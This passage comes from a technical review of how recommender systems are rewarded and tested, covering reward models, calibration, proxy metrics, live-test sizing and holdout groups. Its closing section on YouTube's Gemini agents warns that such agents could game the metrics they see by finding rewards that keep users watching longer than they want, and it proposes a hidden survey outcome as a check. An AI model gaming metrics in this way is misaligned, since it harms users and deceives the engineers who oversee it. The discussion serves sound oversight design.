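*OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar change in Kuaishou's shopping search. The earlier system used a separately trained reward model. The new reward is the sum of three parts: points for generating a product that the user clicked on or bought, an estimate of the product's click rate based on past responses, and a grade for how well the product matches the query. An existing relevance system supplies the grade, so the new reward still depends partly on an automated judgement.

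The offline comparison was mixed. It used 30,000 clicks and 7,229 purchases, and measured how often the right product was among the first ten.

| Training after the supervised stage | Purchases | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward system | 22.21% | 25.38% |
| New reward, ordinary GRPO | 22.48% | 24.81% |
| New reward, separate credit for each token | 22.65% | 24.98% |
| Recorded preferences first, then the new reward | 23.14% | 25.68% |

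When trained on the new reward with ordinary GRPO, the system found about 20 more of the purchased products than the old system, but about 170 fewer of the clicked ones. The final version did better on both. It learned first from comparisons in real search logs and then from the new reward, so its better results don't show that the new reward is better by itself.

The team also compared two versions of the new search system with the old one in live tests. The version without the new reward raised the click rate on products by 2.59% and orders by 1.57%. With the new reward and its training method, the gains were 3.98% and 2.11%. Human reviewers found that relevance improved by 1.65% with the new reward and by 1.01% without it. That is encouraging, but the new reward includes relevance directly, and the training method changed at the same time.

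### Matching later behaviour at JD.com

*OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports replacing the reward model in a generative recommender at JD.com. During pre-training, the recommender receives an instruction naming the behaviour to aim for, such as a click or an order. It then generates several lists of products and earns reward for each part of an identifier that matches a product the user later engaged with. Training reinforces only the best list. A copy of the model that can see some of the user's future behaviour provides more detailed guidance during training.

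The team compared this system with one trained on a reward model. The table shows how often each system's first-place product, or any of its 512 candidates, was one that the user engaged with.

| Version | First place | Top 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pre-trained model | 4.62% | 43.24% |
| Old pre-trained model, then reward model | 5.54% | 43.09% |
| New system, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% |
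| New system, matching reward added | 5.64% | 43.65% |
| New system, matching reward and future-informed guidance | 5.64% | 44.14% |

The complete new system beat the reward-model system in both columns, but the matching reward explains little of this. Supervised training alone had already put the new system ahead in the top 512, and adding the matching reward didn't change that figure. The new model was also ahead after pre-training, when it found a suitable product in its top 512 in 43.82% of cases, compared with 43.24% for the old one. That gap of 0.58 points accounts for more than half of the final lead of 1.05 points. As in the tests of ReRe, the measures also favour the new system because they check for the same recorded choices as its reward.

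The live tests covered six parts of JD.com's service, but only one tested the change in post-training. The value of sales there rose by 4.25%, with a p-value of 0.048, while the measures of clicks and conversions didn't change significantly. If the change had no real effect and the three measures were independent, the chance of at least one result this significant would be about 14%. The baseline was also the existing production system, so the test didn't isolate the effect of changing the reward.

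### Other choices in 2026

Some teams moved towards learned rewards. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that writes tags for retrieving products. The previous version was rewarded when its tags retrieved products the user had chosen. Several outputs for the same user often received the same reward, which gave training no basis for preferring one over another. The new reward is the average of the 100 highest scores that the production ranking model gives to the retrieved products. It separates the outputs better, but it also rewards the language model for retrieving products that the ranking model overrates.

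*RedMall* (2026) adds points for logged behaviour to the reward model's predicted click and purchase rates, because the model may miss part of what users prefer. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) gives rewards from recorded feedback only to complete lists that users saw, and leaves newly generated lists out of that part of training.

Live results from JD.com show that learned rewards can succeed or fail within the same company. JD.com's *GenRec* (2026), which shares only its name with Netflix's system, tested the same base model with and without training on a learned reward. Each version received 10% of homepage traffic for a month. Compared with the production system, the version without this training increased clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%, while the version with it increased them by 9.5% and 8.7%.

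By contrast, Xu and colleagues tested GRPO combined with imitation for two weeks in March and found no significant change in the main engagement measures, although some predicted rewards had improved offline. Neither test included a version trained on recorded responses to the same recommendations.

### An experiment that would isolate the choice

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) offers a useful design for an offline trial. It trains policies on Amazon shopping data with a learned reward, an exact-match reward or a random number for each valid recommendation. The random reward helps show which changes come from reinforcement learning itself. The study examines whether recommendations become concentrated on a few products, and finds that the policy trained on the learned reward exploits the part of the score that is the same for every user.

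A live experiment at Kuaishou could build on the play-time rule. Four groups would start from the same trained recommender, and the first three would use the same reinforcement learning method and the same number of examples.

| Group | Training examples | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Videos shown to users | 1 if the adjusted play time was in the top quarter, otherwise 0 |
| Predicted | The same videos | Predicted probability of a top-quarter play time |
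| Generated | Videos generated by the policy | Predicted probability of a top-quarter play time |
| Control | No extra examples | No reinforcement learning |

Comparing the first two groups would answer the main question. Their rewards would have the same average if the model were accurate, so any difference would come from noise in the responses or errors in the predictions. The team should use the predicted probabilities without rounding them to 0 or 1, and fit the model without the responses its predictions will replace. It should leave out dislikes at first, because otherwise only the recorded group would learn from them directly.

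Comparing the predicted and generated groups would show whether it helps to score videos that users haven't seen. Comparing the recorded group with the control would show whether feedback adds anything to supervised training. Each reward should be used to train at least two policies independently, given how much the two runs of OneRec-V2's feedback version differed.

The margins in *PROMISE* suggest that a one-week test on Kuaishou would need about 6.5% of users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference in time spent. Detecting the 0.03-point gap from the OneRec-V2 comparison would need about 73% in each group, which is impossible because two equal groups can each contain at most 50% of users.

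The recorded and predicted groups should first train on the same log. Each should then learn from responses to its own recommendations, and the team should refit the predicted group's reward model on that group's responses. The team could then compare the predicted share of top-quarter plays with the actual share. If the predicted share kept rising while the actual share stayed flat, the policy would be exploiting the model's errors. If both rose but users were no more satisfied, the problem would be the play-time signal, and switching to recorded responses wouldn't fix it.

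## Testing a reward before and after launch

A team can test a new reward in stages, starting with the cheapest. Each stage can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Predictions on held-out data | Errors in the reward model |
| Past A/B tests | A reward that rises when the long-term outcome falls |
| Offline evaluation of the policy | Poor recommendations, among items that the log covers |
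| Live test | Harm to an outcome that the reward leaves out |
| Holdout groups and monitoring | Effects that develop slowly or appear only at full scale |

A team that trains on recorded responses has no reward model to check, so it can start with the second test.

### Accuracy on held-out data

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example, such as a click, above a random negative one. A model can have a good AUC and still be useless as a reward. Suppose half of a service's users click on 40% of their recommendations and the other half on 5%. If a model outputs 0.40 for every item shown to the first group and 0.05 for every item shown to the second, its AUC is 0.75. But it gives all of a user's candidates the same score, so a policy can't learn from it which item to recommend. Calculating AUC separately for each user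 would reveal the problem, since each would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

AUC also does not depend on the size of the scores, which matters if the reward adds several predictions together or uses a fixed cut-off. *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* (2025) describes a model trained to maximise AUC when predicting which home bookings will lead to support requests. The team had to convert its scores into probabilities before adding them to the ranking formula.

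A model is **calibrated** if its predictions match actual frequencies. For example, users finish about 60% of the videos for which it predicts a finish rate of 0.6. But a model can be calibrated on the whole log and still be badly wrong about the items that users end up seeing. Suppose it predicts 0.6 for 1,000 videos, and users would finish 600 of them. A later stage then selects 100 of these videos using information that the model lacks, and users finish only 50. The same model's predictions are 10 percentage points too high for the selected videos.

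In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Microsoft's search advertising, where the model predicts whether an ad is relevant to a query. The average calibration error was under 2 percentage points across all candidates but about 8 points among those left after filtering. Refitting the scores to the remaining ads reduced the error by 60% in one region and 71% in another. The effect was smaller when the team simulated selection on Kuaishou's public data, where the average error never exceeded about 1.2 points.

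A policy trained against a reward model also selects items, so the team should check calibration on the policy's own recommendations as soon as it has responses to them. Before launch, responses to random items are the best substitute. The random part of the Kuaishou log contains about 156 responses per video. If users finish a video half the time, the standard error of the completion rate is 4 percentage points for one video and 0.4 for a group of 100. That is precise enough to check whether the model overrates some kind of video. But Gao and colleagues removed advertisements and other spam from the random pool, so this test wouldn't catch a model that overrates spam.

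A reward model that predicts better doesn't always produce a better policy. On benchmark tasks outside recommendation, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that reward models with clearly different held-out scores produced policies that performed about equally well. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) got its best policies from training objectives that were very poor estimates of a policy's value, because those objectives were easier to optimise. Held-out accuracy is therefore more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among good ones.

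### Agreement with past A/B tests

For the second test, the team calculates the proposed reward for both groups in each past A/B test and compares the difference between the groups with the effect on the long-term outcome. *PROXIMA* (2026) sets three conditions for a reliable proxy. The effects on the proxy should correlate with the long-term effects, the proxy should usually lead to the same launch decision as the long-term outcome, and both should hold for different groups of users.

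In this invented example, a team compares two possible rewards.

| Change tested | Clicks | Predicted satisfaction | Days active over two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source of candidates | +1.2% | +0.3% | +0.10% |
| More eye-catching thumbnails | +1.5% | −0.3% | −0.12% |
| Fewer repeated topics | −0.6% | +0.2% | +0.05% |
| More videos from friends | +0.5% | +0.4% | +0.08% |
| More trending videos | +0.8% | −0.2% | −0.06% |
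| Longer videos | −0.3% | +0.1% | −0.04% |

Clicks moved in the same direction as days active in three of six tests, and predicted satisfaction did so in five. If the team had launched every change that increased clicks, the effects on days active would have added up to zero. Launching every change that increased predicted satisfaction would have added 0.19% to days active, out of a possible 0.23%.

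The number of recommendations can distort such comparisons. If a change leads people to watch 10% more videos and lowers the share they dislike from 1% to 0.95%, total dislikes still rise by 4.5%. *DCEO* (2026), which studies shopping search, therefore compares rates over a fixed number of impressions.

Noise is harder to deal with. If chance puts more enthusiasts in the treatment group, clicks and days active will both look higher even if the change did nothing. With M users in each group, the covariance between the measured effects is

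covariance of the true effects + (2/M) × covariance of the two measures across users

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, simulated tests with a million users per group, in which half of the apparent agreement came from noise. Running more tests of the same size doesn't help, because each has the same problem. They propose splitting the users in each test, choosing the winning version with one part and measuring its effect on the outcome with the other.

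They applied this method to 123 past tests at Netflix. A rule based partly on a new proxy metric would have increased the total gain in the long-term outcome by an estimated 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The evidence was borderline by the usual standard, but Netflix adopted the rule because the possible gain was large and the change was easy to make.

High agreement can also be misleading when most tests have no clear effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time, but the forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

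Past tests are also a poor guide to a new kind of change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. One participant warned that a team might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. The old correlation is weak evidence of what those notifications would do. Training a policy creates the same problem, because the policy may increase the reward in ways that none of the past changes did.

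### Offline evaluation and its circularity

The team can estimate how well a trained policy would do before showing its recommendations to anyone. Deffayet and colleagues found 24 papers from 2017 to 2022 that evaluated reinforcement learning recommenders offline, and 22 of them used next-item prediction. This test hides the next item a user interacted with and checks whether the policy ranks it near the top.

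The test ignores how a recommendation affects the rest of the session, which is usually the reason for using reinforcement learning. It also gives higher scores to policies that resemble the old system, since the hidden item is often one that the old system recommended. Most seriously, it can miss a terrible first choice. A policy that ranks a badly overrated video first and the hidden item second gets an excellent score, even though users of a feed that shows only the top video would see the overrated one.

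Importance-weighted evaluation avoids these faults in principle, but it can be circular. In the earlier example with enthusiasts, wrong weights valued the niche item at 0.86 instead of 0.4. A policy trained with those weights would recommend the niche item to everyone, and an evaluation with the same weights would also score this as the best choice. Deffayet and colleagues point out that such a policy can look optimal however badly it performs.

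Judging a policy with its own reward model has the same flaw. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good videos, the winner had a true watch share of 50%, but the model that chose it predicted 66.2% and would give the same figure when used to evaluate the choice. A second model with independent errors would predict 50% on average, but two models trained on the same log usually share some errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the second model would still overestimate the winner's share by 0.6 × 16.2 ≈ 10 points. Matveev and colleagues make a related criticism of OneRec's original training method, which they say achieves agreement with the ranking model rather than optimising long-term reward.

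A policy can be tested without weights or a model if the log contains choices made at random. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a Pinterest policy that chooses the settings of a ranking formula. For some requests, Pinterest picked the settings at random. The team trained the policy on 14 days of these requests, then evaluated it on those from a separate seven-day period where the random settings matched the ones the policy would have chosen. About one request in 20 would match if there were 20 possible settings, but almost none would if a policy had to choose from a catalogue of a million videos.

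For a large catalogue, Deffayet and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the policy's behaviour the log covers and evaluating that part separately. A team can probably reject a policy that does badly even on items the log covers. If the policy does well on those items but mostly recommends others, only a live test can show whether it works well overall.

### The size of a live test

A live test should measure at least one outcome that the reward leaves out. If a team rewards watch time and watch time rises, the policy has learned its task, but the team still doesn't know whether users are better off. Return visits, survey answers or complaints would provide separate evidence.

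Such tests need a great many users. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number in each group:

n = 2(z + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between users, δ is the smallest effect the team wants to detect, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting it. With the usual 5% significance level, z is 1.96 and 2(z + 0.84)² is about 16. Suppose the standard deviation of time spent is 1.5 times the mean and the team wants to detect a change of 0.1%. It needs

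16 × 1.5² / 0.001² = 36 million users in each group

Detecting a change of 0.05% would take 144 million users per group. The team can reduce the number of users needed by predicting each user's time spent from their earlier behaviour and subtracting that prediction from their time spent during the test. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with time spent during the test, 18 million users per group are enough to detect a 0.1% change.

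Long-term outcomes are noisy, so teams are tempted to rely on a more sensitive measure. Chou studied 15 Netflix tests with two metrics, which he calls "clicks" and "plays". Plays mattered more to the business, but only about 25% of the tested versions had a significant effect on them, compared with about 60% for clicks. Chou calculated that the best decision rule would give plays 48% of the weight with 5 million users per group, and about 90% with 25 million.

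Relying on clicks alone can become riskier as a test gets larger. In Chou's simulations, larger tests detected more changes that improved the proxy but had no effect on the outcome.

### Long-running holdout groups

After launch, a service can keep a small random group of users on the old reward for months. This **holdout group** helps measure effects that take longer to develop than a typical test lasts. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that on social media, a ranking change's effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, about 15% of the total has appeared after one week and 88% after three months. Detecting 15% of an effect takes about 45 times as many users as detecting all of it.

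Some effects also reverse over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. At YouTube, lowering the rank of "trashy" videos reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a holdout group.

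Sigerson and colleagues report that such reversals are rare overall. But changes to signals of content quality are among the main exceptions. A new reward can easily change how much weight the recommender gives to quality. Even a few long tests are valuable, because they also show whether the team's short-term measures predict long-term effects.

Keeping a holdout means that engineers must maintain the old system and some users miss out on improvements. If the rest of the service receives dozens of updates in the meantime, the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate the reward's effect, the team would need two groups that receive the same updates and differ only in the reward. Each group's policy should also learn only from its own users' responses, or data collected under one reward will influence the policy trained on the other.

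### What to monitor after launch

The team should watch for the reward rising while return visits and survey answers stay flat. It should also monitor effects on the catalogue, because measures of user activity can miss them.

In a test where OneRec-V2 handled every request for 1% of users, time in the app rose by 0.41% on Kuaishou and 0.96% on Kuaishou Lite, but views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* also gives increases of 11.7% and 7.9% in "cluster density", presumably a measure of how alike the recommended videos are. The architecture had changed too, so these effects can't be attributed to the new reward alone. In the main live test, the new model handled only about a quarter of the requests, which would have diluted any such side effects.

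Even the 1% test would have missed some of the harm from a full launch. Suppose a new video would normally get 1,000 early views. If 1% of users see 44.7% fewer new videos, the video loses four or five views, and the recommender still gets enough responses from the other 99% to judge it. If everyone used the new system, the video would lose about 447 views. The recommender would then have less evidence about new videos, and their creators might post less often. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar limit in experiments that compare algorithmic and chronological feeds, which measure effects on viewers but not on creators.

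A team can limit these effects by setting a minimum share of views for new videos before launch and gradually increasing the share of requests that use the new reward. It could also randomly assign some new videos to receive their usual exposure, then compare them with other new videos on later views and how often their creators post again.

### Letting agents search for a better reward

At YouTube, language model agents now propose rewards and run many of these tests. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as two nested problems. In the inner problem, a ranking model learns to maximise a given reward. In the outer problem, agents change the reward, the architecture or the training algorithm to improve YouTube's main business metrics.

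The agents work in two loops. In the fast loop, an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on logged data. In the slow loop, another agent reviews the candidates once a day, chooses which to test on live users and stops unpromising tests. Both agents use a shared record of past results. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

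The fast loop can compare new architectures by their prediction errors, but it can't compare rewards this way. A reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that combines clicks and satisfaction, so it would have a lower error without being a better reward. For rewards, the agent instead checks how well the trained model's scores correlate with behaviour such as long watches. The table shows some of the live results, with 95% confidence intervals, for metrics that Google doesn't name.

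| Change found by the agents | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the part tested |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New signal in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings for the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

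The new signal indicates whether the user is actively engaged with the site. The agents found the new reward settings in two weeks using only live results, after engineers had tried for several months without improving both metrics. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric.

The system runs around a hundred experiments a week, while engineers run between one and ten, and its language model costs were only about $20,000 over six months. Testing so many changes makes the optimiser's curse a problem again. The intervals for the new signal imply a standard error of about 0.015 percentage points on the metric for all of YouTube. If 100 useless changes went through live tests of that size, the best would appear to raise the metric by about 0.04% by luck, nearly as much as the reported gains from the two reward changes. But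 luck can't plausibly explain the results for the part of YouTube tested, where the gain from the new signal is about seven times its standard error. Testing each winning change again on new users would give an unbiased estimate of its effect.

Repeating the test wouldn't correct a flaw in the metric. If the agents judge rewards by time spent, they will favour any reward that increases it, including one that keeps people watching longer than they want to. More capable models will probably be better at finding such rewards. Google gives its agents several metrics and a limit on how far one of them may rise, which offers some protection, but the agents can see these metrics and search for rewards that satisfy them all. A stronger check would be an outcome the agents never see, such as answers to a new survey, which engineers would consult only when deciding whether to launch. If engineers repeatedly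 sent the agents back to search until that outcome improved, the search would in effect be optimising for it too.
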